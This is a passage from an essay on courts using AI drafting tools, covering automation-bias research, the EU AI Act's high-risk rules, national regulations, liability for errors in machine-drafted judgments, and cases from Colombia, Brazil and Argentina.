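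The way the assistant presented its evidence probably mattered. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which free-text explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while evidence they could check reduced this. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These findings favour giving a judge who is checking a draft links to highlighted pages of the file rather than a paragraph explaining why the draft is right.

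The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. If a judge can accept a paragraph with one click but has to write a justification to change it, the software encourages acceptance. Requiring a short note for acceptance as well, at least on the disputed element, would make the effort more equal.

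Nielsen and colleagues criticize the chat window because it shows one answer from one model and hides how much the answers vary. They recommend showing several answers side by side and marking where they differ. They also suspect that judges turn to models mainly in hard cases, where the models are more likely to fail. They argue from two American judicial opinions and do not test the design on judges.

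Officials in Catalonia depart from a program's estimate of a prisoner's risk of reoffending in only 3.2% of cases, according to Agudo and colleagues, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The judges in Virginia were much more willing to depart from their program's advice.

Training can change which tasks judges give to a model. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, a common-law country, to three groups. The first received an AI assistant that could search Pakistani statutes and judgments, along with training on that tool. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Judges trained on the tool used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. They also used it more for improving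 and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to detect. Districts with more judges trained on the tool resolved more cases, and appeals fell slightly. But appeals are a weak measure of quality, since a losing party may also miss an error.

Courts could not rely on public confidence to detect careless review. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human, but this gap disappeared when a human had the final say, even if that person barely examined the algorithm's recommendation.

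A court can test how well its judges review drafts by putting known errors into drafts for closed cases, such as a missing witness, an outdated article or a wrong sum, and counting how many the judges find. Repeating the test every few months would show whether judges catch a smaller share of the errors as the drafts improve.

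## Who may decide, and who answers for errors

Even when a court tests its judges with planted errors, they will sign some wrong judgments. The losing party may then ask whether the law allowed the court to use software in that way and who must correct the mistake. The law on the first question is mostly new, and part of it does not apply yet.

### Court software on Europe's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, for a longer list of "high-risk" uses. Point 8(a) of that list, *Annex III*, covers systems that help judicial authorities, or others working for them, research and interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to a case.

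The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, interpret this entry as covering systems that help with either research or application. Under the guidelines, classification depends on the purpose the developer gives the system, even if a judge is involved. A court therefore cannot take a drafting tool off the list by promising that a judge will read every draft.

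Under Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a system on the list is not high-risk, and is therefore exempt from the duties, if it poses no significant risk of harm and, for example, performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The table sorts common court tools by the Commission's examples, most of which come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

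| Tool | Class |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of case law | Outside the entry |
| Software that a party's lawyer uses | Outside the entry |
| Proofreading a text that the judge has written | Exempt |
| Sorting similar claims by facts taken from them | Possibly exempt |
| Listing facts that the judge's finished draft leaves out | Exempt, if the tool suggests no answers |
| Choosing articles from the facts and suggesting how they apply | High-risk |
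| Drafting reasons, small-claims decisions or uncontested payment orders | High-risk |

In the bicycle case, a program that points out to the judge that the draft omits the neighbour would probably be exempt, but one that tells the judge that the neighbour is not credible would not. A forecast of eight months falls under the entry if it is intended for the judge, but not if it is intended for the defence lawyer.

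Developers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Carnat, in *Automation as Delegation of Power*, objects that a system with real influence on judges could reach courts without any outside check. Carnat also identifies a gap for general chatbots, which their developers do not intend for courts. The Act partly addresses this gap by placing the developer's duties on anyone who repurposes such a system for a high-risk use. An individual judge could hardly fulfil these duties, so Carnat would place them on the authority that introduced the system, such as a justice ministry. But if a judge uses a chatbot on a private phone, there is no such authority to take them on.

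The guidelines are still a draft and will not bind anyone. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national supervisors are expected to follow the Commission.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs a drafting tool now and does not significantly change its design could therefore use it for more than three years before the duties apply.

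### Does the AI Act forbid a machine judge?

The wording of the AI Act does not support the claim by Engel and colleagues that handing judging over entirely to AI is currently illegal in the European Union, and they cite no article for it. Article 5 bans predicting a person's crimes from profiling alone, among other practices, but not using AI to decide court cases. AI systems for courts are classed as high-risk, and the European Commission states that this does not mean they are prohibited. Its examples of high-risk systems include one that generates decisions in small claims.

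The Act comes closest to reserving judgments for humans in Recital 61, under which AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain a regulation's purpose. The Court of Justice uses them to interpret articles but has held that they are not binding. Article 14 is binding, and it requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can disregard the output or stop the system. From December 2027, a system that issued judgments nobody could stop would breach Article 14.

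Engel and colleagues are probably right that the delegation would be illegal, but for reasons other than the ones they give. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, and the German constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. Carnat concludes from the rule of law and the right to an effective remedy that nobody can formally delegate judicial decisions. The Council of Europe's guidelines on generative AI in courts likewise require that people always have access to a human judge and that an AI system's output never bind the court.

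Some automatic orders can still be lawful. European law protects access to a judge, and a procedure can provide that even if no judge looks at the uncontested cases. Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, for example, has long allowed courts to process payment orders by machine, and a debtor who objects can have a judge decide the claim.

### Data protection and national rules

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for criminal cases. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. By the same logic, a proposed award that judges nearly always adopt might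 count as one even if a judge signs it, though the Court has not ruled on this.

France has gone further since 1978, when its data protection act barred courts from basing a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing meant to evaluate that person's personality. A French court therefore could not base a sentence on an American-style risk score.

Four newer national rules differ in both content and legal force.

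| Country | Rule | Main content | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Law 2019-222, Article 33 | Nobody may reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, compare or predict how they work | 2019 |
| China | Supreme People's Court opinion | AI may not decide in a judge's place, whatever the state of technology, and its output is only for reference | December 2022 |
| Brazil | National Council of Justice, Resolution 615/2025 | The judge remains fully responsible; courts may not justify rulings with tools that predict crime from personality or behaviour | July 2025 |
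| Italy | Law 132/2025, Article 15 | Judges alone decide on the interpretation of the law, the facts, the evidence and the ruling | October 2025 |

The French and Italian rules are statutes. Brazil's resolution binds the courts that the council supervises, and China's opinion, quoted in 第一财经, is a policy of its top court. None of the four rules prevents a judge from having software draft reasons.

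Italy's law reserves the most decisions for judges, but until the AI Act applies in full, it also requires the justice ministry to authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts. This lets a member of the government decide which AI software those judges may use, including in cases against the government.

Breaking the French rule can mean up to five years in prison. The rule protects judges from companies that would sell lawyers a profile of each one, but it also blocks useful research. A study of Beijing judgments found that a few judges sentence very differently from their colleagues, and a similar study using the names in French judgments would be risky. A defendant who suspects that the judge is unusually harsh also cannot lawfully buy the statistics to prove it.

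### One wrong conviction

Suppose a German judge signs the faulty draft in the bicycle case. It contains the statement "The defendant admitted that he wanted to keep the bicycle", although he made no such admission, and it imposes eight months in prison. Four parties contributed to this outcome: the judge, the court administration, the developer and the state.

A ruling belongs to the judge who signs it, whoever wrote it. But judges are rarely personally liable for careless rulings. German prosecutors can charge a judge with perverting the course of justice only for a deliberate breach of the law, which does not include trusting a draft too readily. China seems stricter, since 第一财经 quotes a Supreme People's Court opinion that makes judges answerable for the quality of their cases for life. This lifelong liability covers deliberate breaches of the law and gross negligence that leads to a wrong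 ruling with serious consequences.

The court's administration chose the software and decided how many cases each judge handles. Under the AI Act, the administration is the deployer. Once the duties apply, it will have to assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use, monitor the system and stop using it if a serious risk appears. A judge with 744 cases a year may miss the invented admission mainly because the workload leaves no time to look for it, but the usual rules on responsibility still start with the person who signed.

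The developer has contractual duties to the court but no contract with the convicted person. The EU's new product liability directive, which treats software as a product, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for time in prison or money lost in a lawsuit. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

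The remaining party that could be liable is the state. In Germany, the state takes over its judges' liability, but a judge owes damages for a ruling only if the breach of duty was a crime, and the same limit applies to the state. This rule protects judges' independence and stops losing parties from relitigating the case as a claim for damages. French law requires gross negligence or a denial of justice. Italian law treats a distortion of the evidence as gross negligence, so the invented admission would probably qualify there once the man had exhausted his appeals.

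### What the convicted man can obtain

An appeal is the man's best remedy. If a local court convicted him, he has one week to appeal and can get a new trial of the facts before a regional court. There he can deny the admission in person. He does not have to prove that software caused the mistake, or even know that the court used any.

The defendant could also appeal on points of law alone. A German court must base its verdict on what happened at the trial, and nobody mentioned an admission there, so the higher court could overturn the conviction. It would be much harder to argue that the judge left the decision to the machine, since judges do not have to reveal how they reached a verdict. Logs of when the judge opened the draft and recorded a decision might settle this, if the defence could see them.

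To ask for such logs, he has to know that the court used software. From December 2027, courts that use high-risk systems will have to inform the people concerned, with special rules for criminal cases. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone who suffers a serious adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A judgment already has to explain its main elements, so only the part about the system's role would be new to him. National law may restrict this right.

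Damages are the weakest remedy. If the man served his sentence before a court cleared him, Germany would pay him a flat daily rate, set at €75 in 2020, plus proven financial losses. China bases compensation on the average daily wage. In a civil case, the injured party often gets nothing. Suppose a company loses €10,000 because a draft relied on a repealed article, and nobody notices until the appeal deadline has passed. The judge committed no crime, so the state does not pay, and the product liability directive does not cover the loss. The company may have a claim against its own lawyer, because German courts expect lawyers to point out a court's legal mistakes.

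That result is hard to defend when software saves the court time. The state could pay for proven errors that came from a machine's draft, without asking whether the judge was at fault. This would preserve judges' independence and give the administration a financial reason to buy better software and allow judges time to check its drafts.

### Cartagena, Acre and Esquel

The Paper's *用人工智能判决案件* (2026) recounts the best-known case of a judge using a chatbot. A mother in Cartagena, Colombia, asked a court to exempt her autistic son from therapy fees and make his health insurer pay for transport. On 30 January 2023 the judge ruled for the boy and included ChatGPT's answers to several questions in the judgment. The judge explained that the answers added reasons and saved drafting time but did not replace the decision. Gutiérrez, a professor at Rosario University in Bogotá, called this irresponsible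 and unethical because the tool tends to give false answers.

The Paper observes that ChatGPT's answer matched what the judge had already found in a Constitutional Court precedent, so it added little. The match was lucky, because one of the questions put to ChatGPT was whether the court should grant such claims, which was what the judge had to decide.

In August 2024 the Constitutional Court held in ruling T-323 that the judge had not violated due process, because the judge had completed the decision and its reasons before consulting ChatGPT. The court added that AI must not replace human reasoning, and that judges who use it must be open about it, check its answers and protect personal data. It also ordered the council that runs the judiciary to write guidelines, which appeared that December.

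Like Shenzhen's procedure, the ruling makes the legality of the chatbot's role depend on whether the judge reached a decision before consulting it. The test is sensible, but the parties usually have only the judge's word for the order, because a judge who consulted the chatbot before deciding could write exactly the same judgment. In Cartagena the judge volunteered the information.

The other two cases were discovered from the text itself. In 2023 a federal judge in the Brazilian state of Acre signed a ruling that cited nonexistent decisions of the Superior Court of Justice. The losing side's lawyer searched for the decisions and could not find them. The judge attributed the mistake to overwork and to a staff member who had prepared the text with ChatGPT, and the National Council of Justice opened an inquiry. The explanation shows how responsibility can be spread between a judge who did not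 write the ruling and a staff member who did not decide the case.

Brazil's 2025 resolution makes the judge fully responsible but does not require judges to tell the parties when they use generative AI. A judge may choose whether to mention in the ruling that AI helped write it, although the court's internal system must record this.

In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, Argentina, annulled a robbery conviction and a sentence of two and a half years. The judgment still contained a chatbot's note that the section was ready to copy and paste, and the court could not accept that the judge had done the reasoning. It ordered a new trial before a different judge and reported the first judge to the province's highest court, without requiring proof that the verdict was wrong. If the judge had deleted the note, the conviction would probably have survived this objection.

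### The argument for delegation

The argument for letting machines decide cases rests on the separation of powers. Citizens elect the legislature, which makes the law. Judges, whom voters in most civil-law countries do not choose, only apply it. Montesquieu described them as the mouth that pronounces the words of the law. On this view, anything a judge adds distorts the law, and a machine that applies it more evenly gives citizens more of what their representatives decided.

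The evidence for evenness, such as GPT-5's results on Kansas and Nebraska law, is fairly good. But evenness is valuable only if the model reads the law correctly, and GPT-4.1 was just as even on the Wyoming versions while getting all of them wrong.

The claim that the legislature makes the law needs more qualification. German courts set the limit of 1.1 parts of alcohol per thousand, which is in no statute, and Chinese courts set the sums in yuan that the theft article leaves out. Defenders of delegation can rightly answer that software can apply those figures too.

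The argument's weak step is the claim that judges only apply the law. A term such as "minor value" leaves a choice, as the €40 bicycle showed, and a machine that outputs "€50" has made that choice. The constitution gives the choice to judges on the condition that they are independent, give reasons and face an appeal. That is a reply to defenders who say an unelected judge has no better claim to make it. De Oliveira, in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, considers it more important to preserve reasons that a losing party can contest than to prohibit or license AI as such.

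The argument does work for cases that leave nothing to choose, such as an undisputed €50 bill.

### The arguments against

Parties have a right to a judge whom the law designates in advance. Germany's constitution guarantees this "lawful judge" so that nobody, least of all the government, can pick a judge to suit a case. If courts shared software, the same unseen system would in effect advise every judge. A legislature could address this by creating a software tribunal by statute, with a right to go to a human judge. The tribunal would be lawful in form but could hardly be independent, because whoever runs the software could replace it within days, whereas a minister cannot dismiss a judge over a ruling.

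Judges may also remain formally independent while their actual independence weakens. Carnat warns that they could end up merely validating an algorithm's recommendations. According to 第一财经, some people inside Chinese courts similarly fear that drafting tools may go beyond assistance and influence decisions that judges are supposed to reach independently. Liu Zhuang, the legal scholar who studies the Shenzhen system, replies that judges in China and abroad already consult commercial chatbots privately, and that a system under the courts' control is safer. He is probably right that it is safer, but unlike a chatbot that individual judges consult privately, a national system influences all judges in the same direction.

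Suppose German courts hear 2,000 cases a year in which the thief broke a lock to take something worth between €25 and €50. If half of the judges set the limit for "minor value" at €25 and half at €50, about 1,000 defendants face the higher sentencing range. If judges instead accept the default in a national drafting tool, all 2,000 face it when the default is €25, and none do when it is €50. Whoever sets the default affects more defendants than any trial judge does, without hearing any of them.

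Supreme courts already settle disputed points of law for everyone, which makes treatment more equal. Defenders of central software can also argue that a published setting is easier to challenge than the habits of several hundred judges. But a supreme court hears the parties before it decides, and it publishes its reasons. A software default could meet a similar standard if a body of judges set it, explained it, kept a public record of changes and marked the point as disputed in each draft. The Supreme People's Court controls China's national platform and, unlike a ministry or a contractor, at least has the authority to interpret statutes.

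The last objection is that software may make settled interpretations of the law harder to change. Before Korea's Supreme Court accepted conscientious objection in 2018, a few trial judges acquitted objectors against its case law from 2004 onwards, and more followed. Software trained on the earlier judgments would have drafted convictions throughout, and each acquittal would have looked like an error. Most judges conform even without software, and German local courts follow the federal courts almost without exception. But the few who do not conform provide the arguments that lead a supreme court to reconsider. A judge who has to reject a fluent draft, answer an alert and write the contrary reasons alone needs more determination than the Korean judges did.

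Software could also make dissent easier, for example by drafting the strongest case against the settled reading whenever a judge asks. A court can check whether its system makes dissent more or less common by counting how often judges depart from settled case law before and after they get the system.

### What the public will accept

In a 2025 Chinese survey, fewer than one in five internet users were willing to trust large language models in the justice system. A law and digital economy centre linked to the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing was among the organisers. The result is a warning, but a vague one, because trusting a model to search statutes is quite different from trusting one to convict people. The survey also covered internet users rather than the whole population.

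According to 第一财经, part of the distrust may arise because people mistakenly imagine a machine that takes in a case and issues a verdict, while in Shenzhen the judge decides first. The fairness experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues give this explanation some support. But their participants were satisfied even with a human who barely looked at the recommendation, so a court could win public approval with little review, and that approval would not show whether its review was any good.

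*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports American experiments in which people thought human judges fairer than AI judges. A hearing and a decision they could understand narrowed the gap. A hearing costs far more than having a judge sign off on the decision, but it does more for the party, who gets a chance to raise relevant facts.

To reduce distrust, Liu Zhuang proposes that courts publish all their judgments so that outsiders can check them. Publication would help more if each judgment also recorded whether software had drafted the reasons, which Brazilian courts already log internally. Researchers could then compare how often higher courts overturn judgments with and without machine-drafted reasons. They would have to compare similar cases, since judges in Shenzhen told Liu that they hardly use the system for small loans.
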